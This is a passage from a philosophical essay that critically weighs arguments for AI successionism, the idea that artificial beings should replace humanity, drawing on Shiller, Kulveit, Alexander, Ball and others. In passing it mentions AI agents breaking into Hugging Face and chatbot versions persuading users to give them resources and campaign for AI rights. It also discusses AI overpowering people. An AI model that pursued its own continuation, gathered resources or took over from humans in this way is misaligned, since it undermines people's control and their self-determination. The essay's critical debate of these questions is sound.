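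5. So once such beings are possible, people should arrange their own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. Under his proposal, people would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says this would be "the good and decent thing" but does not say that people have a duty to do it.

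Shiller defends premise 3, the duty to improve future lives, by starting from a claim that many people accept, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by doing far greater damage to future generations. This claim is harder to explain than it looks, because a decision to keep burning coal affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and so changes who is alive a century later. The people who live with the resulting floods would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the decision has not made any of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Shiller infers that the duty concerns how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. He sees no good reason why people should have to avoid making future lives worse but have no reason to make them better. He adds that most policies with long-term effects do some good and some harm, so someone who counted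 only the harm would have to reject nearly all of them.

This shows that benefits to future generations should count for something, but not that they should count as much as harms. Someone who gave harms twice the weight of benefits could still approve most useful policies. But she might also have to accept Shiller's conclusion if the benefits were as great and the harms as small as he expects.

The sacrifice is harder to keep small than Shiller suggests. He allows anyone who wants natural children to have them. Suppose that 99 per cent of eight billion people choose artificial children, and the remaining 80 million average three children per couple. If their descendants do the same, their numbers grow by half in each generation and pass eight billion again after 12 generations, or about 300 years. Voluntary extinction therefore requires nearly everyone to agree in every generation. Otherwise,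 somebody would have to stop the rest from having children by force, which Shiller says his proposal does not justify.

Premise 4, about limited resources, also supports less than he concludes. Suppose the resources that give one person a welfare of 50 could support ten artificial beings with a welfare of 90 each. Their total welfare would be 900, so there is a strong reason to create them. But if they could use the sunlight that misses the Earth, removing people would increase their resources by only a tiny fraction. Someone who cares only about total welfare would still want the Earth's share, because it could support a great many good lives. Anyone who gives some weight to the wishes of existing people could create the successors and leave humanity alone.

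### Three replies to Shiller's critics

Shiller considers the objection that imperfections make human lives better because achievements mean more when they are difficult. He answers that designers could give artificial beings whatever difficulties were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right amount of misery by luck. Parents do not deliberately give their children weaknesses, such as being bad with money, to make later achievements mean more.

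Another possibility is to improve people instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks it would be easier to design good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that evolved under other pressures, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. These are engineering claims, so his case for replacing people would be weaker if enhancement proved easy or people learned to live on much less.

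A third objection is that humanity adds to the diversity of the world, as pandas and whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than people do, that people have destroyed a great deal of natural diversity, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species. He also mentions, as about equally plausible, the stronger thesis that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, which would end the suffering of wild animals and free more resources. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject his premises, and Shiller himself says that his argument may be read as a reductio, an argument that discredits its assumptions by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from them.

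### If the successors feel nothing

Shiller's utopia would be worth little if none of its inhabitants could enjoy it. He assumes they would be conscious, arguing briefly that engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do and should eventually be able to build creatures that act as people do. It would then be hard to deny that these creatures feel as people do. The argument is weaker for AI trained on human writing, since a system could learn to talk about feelings whether or not it had any.

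In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the writer Scott Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, so that anything clever enough to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are. But consciousness may belong to only a few kinds of processing. Alexander notes that in humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AI has nothing like them.

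Doubt about consciousness doesn't necessarily defeat the argument from greater value. In the numerical example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the successors are conscious, and that their lives are worth nothing if they are not. Replacing people is worth 0.3 × 900 = 270 on average, still more than the 50 from not replacing them. This simple calculation favours replacement whenever the chance is above 50 ÷ 900, or about 5.6 per cent. Someone who followed it at 30 per cent would accept a 70 per cent risk of ending all experience on Earth.

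Waiting would be better even by this calculation. If people could first find out whether the successors were conscious, they would get 900 if they were and keep 50 if they were not, for an average of 0.3 × 900 + 0.7 × 50 = 305. So someone who cares only about maximising value still has a reason to delay replacement while uncertain, unless delay would lose a great deal of value or nobody could ever find out.

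Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça made a more limited proposal in 2024. They regard human extinction as a tragedy but suggest preparing AI successors in case a pandemic or runaway climate change makes extinction unavoidable. They seem to allow that these successors might have no experiences at all.

*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, objects that the effort of creating successors as insurance against human extinction might be better put into preventing extinction. The insurance might also fail if AI caused the disaster, because a hostile superintelligence might want the successors' computers for itself. If people had a friendly AI strong enough to protect the successors, it could presumably protect people too. The commentary accepts that it would be irresponsible to plan only for success in preventing extinction, so it goes on to consider what would be gained if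 the successors outlived humanity.

On one theory of personal identity, a person continues to exist as long as later mental states, such as memories and intentions, connect to earlier ones in the right way. If a system could have such states without feeling anything, a person might survive as an unconscious machine. Some goods, such as knowledge and achievement, might not depend on experience either. The commentary describes these assumptions as doubtful and questions whether anyone would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote great novels that nobody would ever consciously read.

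The same doubt applies to successors who are not continuations of anyone. The commentary describes a world in which programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, keep advancing science and culture but no conscious beings exist. If that world has little value, successors are insurance against extinction only if they are conscious, and people would need a way to test for consciousness before relying on them.

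### What the successors would want

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. His question covers whether the AI's life would be good for the AI itself and whether the AI would make the world good. These two questions can have different answers, as the following cases show.

| | It fills the world with good lives | It fills the world with paperclips |
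|---|---|---|
| **The AI has experiences** | A conscious civilisation that looks after its members | One being, perhaps a contented one, surrounded by paperclips |
| **The AI has no experiences** | An unfeeling caretaker of happy creatures | No experience anywhere |

A successor's consciousness would be neither necessary nor sufficient for a good future. An AI without consciousness that looked after billions of happy creatures would bring about a much better future than a contented AI that killed them and made paperclips.

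Alexander would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if, besides being conscious, they were clearly distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind, and if they cared about art and philosophy. He suspects that ruthless optimisation for one goal could remove such interests from an AI. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would have a use for physics but not for music. He thinks the likely outcome lies somewhere between a galaxy of cheerful robots and a galaxy of paperclips, and that AIs he would be comfortable leaving the future to won't appear by default.

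Many successionists assume that AI successors would be worth having. Shiller argues that cruelty and prejudice come from human evolution and are not inevitable in an intelligent being. He is right, but the orthogonality thesis implies that kindness is not inevitable either. He also expects designers to choose their creations' traits, whereas developers now train AI systems and discover many of their traits afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned habits that nobody chose. If developers could reliably instil deep care and loyalty, as Shiller's premise 2 requires, they would have solved most of the alignment problem. They could then make AIs that cared about people and had no wish to replace them.

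Faggella's position is harder to attack in this way, because an AI with bad values would not be a worthy successor. But his definition doesn't make a worthy successor more likely. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit complains that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if it applied to whatever form is likely without intervention. Someone who wants a worthy successor has as much reason as anyone to oppose an AI race that would probably produce an unworthy one.

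### Successors as children

Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children", and the economist Robin Hanson also describes AIs as descendants. Sutton compares controlling AI with controlling a child. Kulveit quotes the claim that parents guide and teach their children, who then "grow into their own beings", and that AI will be no different. A researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction because AI systems learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

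People can care a great deal about descendants they will never meet. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that doing so could give human lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after our own. A composer might care that someone will still play her music in a thousand years, and might not mind if the player is a machine. This gives her a reason to want artificial listeners and players as well as human ones, but no reason to want the human ones to disappear.

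An AI isn't a welcome successor just because humans created it. A machine that turned the planet into paperclips would also have human makers, and it might have learned from human writing too. The comparison between AI and children depends on resemblance as well as origin. Parents can accept a child's independence partly because the child shares their needs and feelings, and has usually learned to care about other people. Even then, grown children live under laws that they can't rewrite alone, and they don't normally force their parents out of the family home to inherit it.

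Whether an AI could be one of us depends on what we are. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli compares two views. Animalism holds that each of us is a human organism, in which case no purely artificial system could be one of us. Psychological theories hold that we are minds or selves. In their favor, a human organism might survive on life support after its mind was gone, and many people believe they would go wherever their brain went in a transplant. On these theories, an AI with the right kind of mind might count as one of us, and its survival might mean that humanity had not died out.

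Sauchelli imagines descendants who have become a new species because of environmental damage, but who still speak some of our languages and appreciate most of our culture. Many people would not call that extinction. It is difficult, however, to define "us" in a way that includes these descendants but excludes a dangerous AI. An AI that can discuss Shakespeare already meets part of the description, so we would also have to specify which feelings, memories and concerns a successor must share with us.

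If "humanity" were defined broadly enough to include AI successors, the extinction of *Homo sapiens* could sound like a mere change in who belongs to humanity. But the definition would not change what happened to the people who had wanted children and grandchildren of their own.

### From "will" to "ought"

Sutton predicts that succession is inevitable and concludes that people should not resist it. The prediction alone can't support that conclusion. Everyone will die, but this doesn't make it wrong to see a doctor. It also seems odd to urge people not to resist if their resistance could not change the outcome.

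A more sensible version of the argument is that people have no duty to attempt the impossible, and that a hopeless struggle might make things worse. If succession were certain, this would be a good reason to spend less effort on stopping it. But people might still be able to influence when it happened, what the successors valued and how they treated the remaining humans.

Kulveit quotes another version of this argument from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to start it. This resembles Vinge's claim that competition would defeat any ban. If a company's restraint would change nothing, that might excuse the company for taking part, but it wouldn't make the result good.

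In a passage quoted by Kulveit, Verdon argues from physics that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy, and that his movement should speed this up. Even if the physics is right, his conclusion depends on the further claim that whatever the universe favours is good. Forest fires turn free energy into entropy very quickly, but people don't consider that a reason to let them burn.

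The forecast is that someone will build superintelligent AI and that people will then be unable to keep control. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball uses that name for a widespread belief that humans will lose their primacy in world affairs, or at least that it is very hard to imagine how they could keep it. He thinks many people who hold the belief dislike the prospect. He rejects the belief but admits that it is difficult to describe how people could stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines. *Being Against Handoverism* argues that every alternative to a handover is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. If that is correct, the handover is inevitable only once people have built superintelligence, and they can still decide whether to build it.

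### Siding with one's own kind

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for preferring humans to digital minds. Speciesism means giving a being less consideration simply because of its species, and the word suggests a comparison with racism. If an AI could suffer as much as a person, the fact that it was made of silicon would be a poor reason to ignore its pain.

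Critics of successionism can accept this and still side with humanity. A father may love his daughter more than a cleverer and kinder child down the road and refuse to trade her for that child, and few people would call him a bigot. Samuel makes a related point in Vox, writing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us."

Successionists can reply that racists also say they prefer their own kind, and that people rightly resist some of their natural feelings. This is a fair warning, so the defence of partiality needs a limit. The father may feed his daughter first, but he may not steal another child's dinner to do it. Likewise, people may decline to make way for successors, but they may not torment conscious AIs that already exist or deny them any place in the world. The charge of speciesism is therefore a strong objection to cruelty to AI, but it gives people little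 reason to give up their wish to go on living.

Alexander tests the charge by imagining a fleet of aliens, more advanced than people and presumably conscious, on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He guesses that even Page would side with humanity, and asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people was a racist. Alexander appeals to basic rights to life, liberty and property, which don't depend on who is superior. He would be most willing to accept AI successors if they did not want to replace people by force.

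The case shows that superiority doesn't justify killing. It doesn't count against Shiller's proposal, in which nobody dies early or loses anything by force. People who object to a peaceful replacement need a reason in addition to rights, such as partiality.

Humans made law, music and morality from primitive beginnings, and Ball thinks this history gives them a claim to the civilisation they built. A citizen doesn't lose her standing because a neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why she should lose it when a cleverer machine arrives. The comparison with citizens works well, but the appeal to history is less secure. A baby born today has built none of this civilisation, and Ball concedes that machines that have read nearly the whole written record are heirs "in some sense". The baby's claim comes from belonging to the community, so the argument again depends on partiality.

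Partiality does not require humanity to stay the same. Samuel thinks a humanism that defends only people as they are now is inadequate, because humans have always changed; the farmed diet, for example, reshaped their jaws. Someone could welcome great changes over many generations, as long as each generation wanted them and nobody forced out the people who did not. These conditions would rule out most scenarios successionists discuss, which take decades rather than millennia.

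### Who could agree to it

A decision to replace humanity would affect everyone, but only a few people could make it. One biologist at the New York symposium wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution, and expected that only a select group would make the transition. He did not explain how the rest of humanity would agree to this.

Kulveit argues that most people want their own children to inherit the future, so successionists could succeed only by force or trickery. A referendum would not solve the problem, because even if 90 per cent of the world voted for extinction, they would have no right to end the family lines of the other 10 per cent. Majorities may decide many things for a minority, such as its taxes, but the minority can normally vote again later, which extinction would make impossible.

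Kulveit also thinks present people have no right to decide for all the humans who might live later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to bring them here. These points are less convincing. Nobody can ask potential humans to consent to extinction, but nobody can ask potential successors to consent to never being created either. Many ancestors also wanted to preserve religions and kingdoms that their descendants gave up without doing wrong. The case for requiring consent is clearest for people who are alive.

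Creating successors without replacing anyone would still require some kind of permission, because it would put everyone else at risk. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, says in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future. He thinks governments should make it a crime to try to build AI that could overpower people and is designed to be self-interested. On this view, hoping for a worthy successor doesn't give a developer the right to take that risk.

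The heads of AI companies do not openly defend a handover. *Being Against Handoverism* reproduces a statement that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made after a news report linked the company with the idea of giving decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei denied wanting anything of the sort. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination to get them. He thinks the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. His argument doesn't depend on AI governing badly, so it also counts against a wise and kind successor that nobody had chosen.

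Consent also has to be informed. The posthuman impasse makes this difficult because people may be unable to assess successors before making them, and successors that already exist could influence the verdict. Kulveit observes that some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though these versions had not made much progress in moral philosophy. A population that gladly preferred its successors, as Faggella's test requires, might have recognised their wisdom or merely been swayed by their skill at persuasion. To guard against this, people could keep the decision open for a long time and reconsider it after living with the AIs without depending on them.

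Kulveit would also postpone the choice. He thinks people could become much wiser, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover after long reflection. His view allows that a handover might be permissible later, but it doesn't support developers who want to act now.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionism appeals to people who build AI. Most of them know the basic arguments that AI could be disastrous and work on it anyway, but they also want to think well of themselves. Kulveit expects the resulting cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, to be greatest among people close to the most advanced systems, especially as those systems approach human ability.

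People may also be sad that their skills will become obsolete, afraid of extinction, or anxious not to end up on the losing side of history. These feelings add to the strain, as does having learned from the past few centuries that technical progress usually makes life better. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves the strain, because it presents engineers as heroes and the loss of human control as a good outcome.

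According to Kulveit, such a story can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it. People combine existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, sympathy for oppressed minds and faith in progress, and repeat the combinations that make them feel better. AI systems may spread the ideas too. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can win users' affection and protection, so people may copy and promote versions that make such claims.

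This account is plausible, but Kulveit offers no survey or experiment to support it. Another possible explanation is that people who already think silicon minds could matter as much as human ones are more likely to choose a career in AI. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could ask engineers about successionism before they join an AI company and again a few years later.

A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that psychologising opponents before answering their arguments is bad form, and that someone could write a very similar essay about belief in AI risk. Kulveit replied that he has partly similar concerns about the spread of doom-laden ideas. He had said at the start that he was asking why successionist ideas spread, not whether they are true, although he believes they are false.

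An engineer might find Shiller's conclusion comforting or convenient, but that doesn't make it false or weaken his premises. If Kulveit's account is right, though, engineers at AI companies may be drawn to the belief that succession would be good whether or not it is true. In that case, their agreement is poor evidence for the belief, even if they know the technology best.
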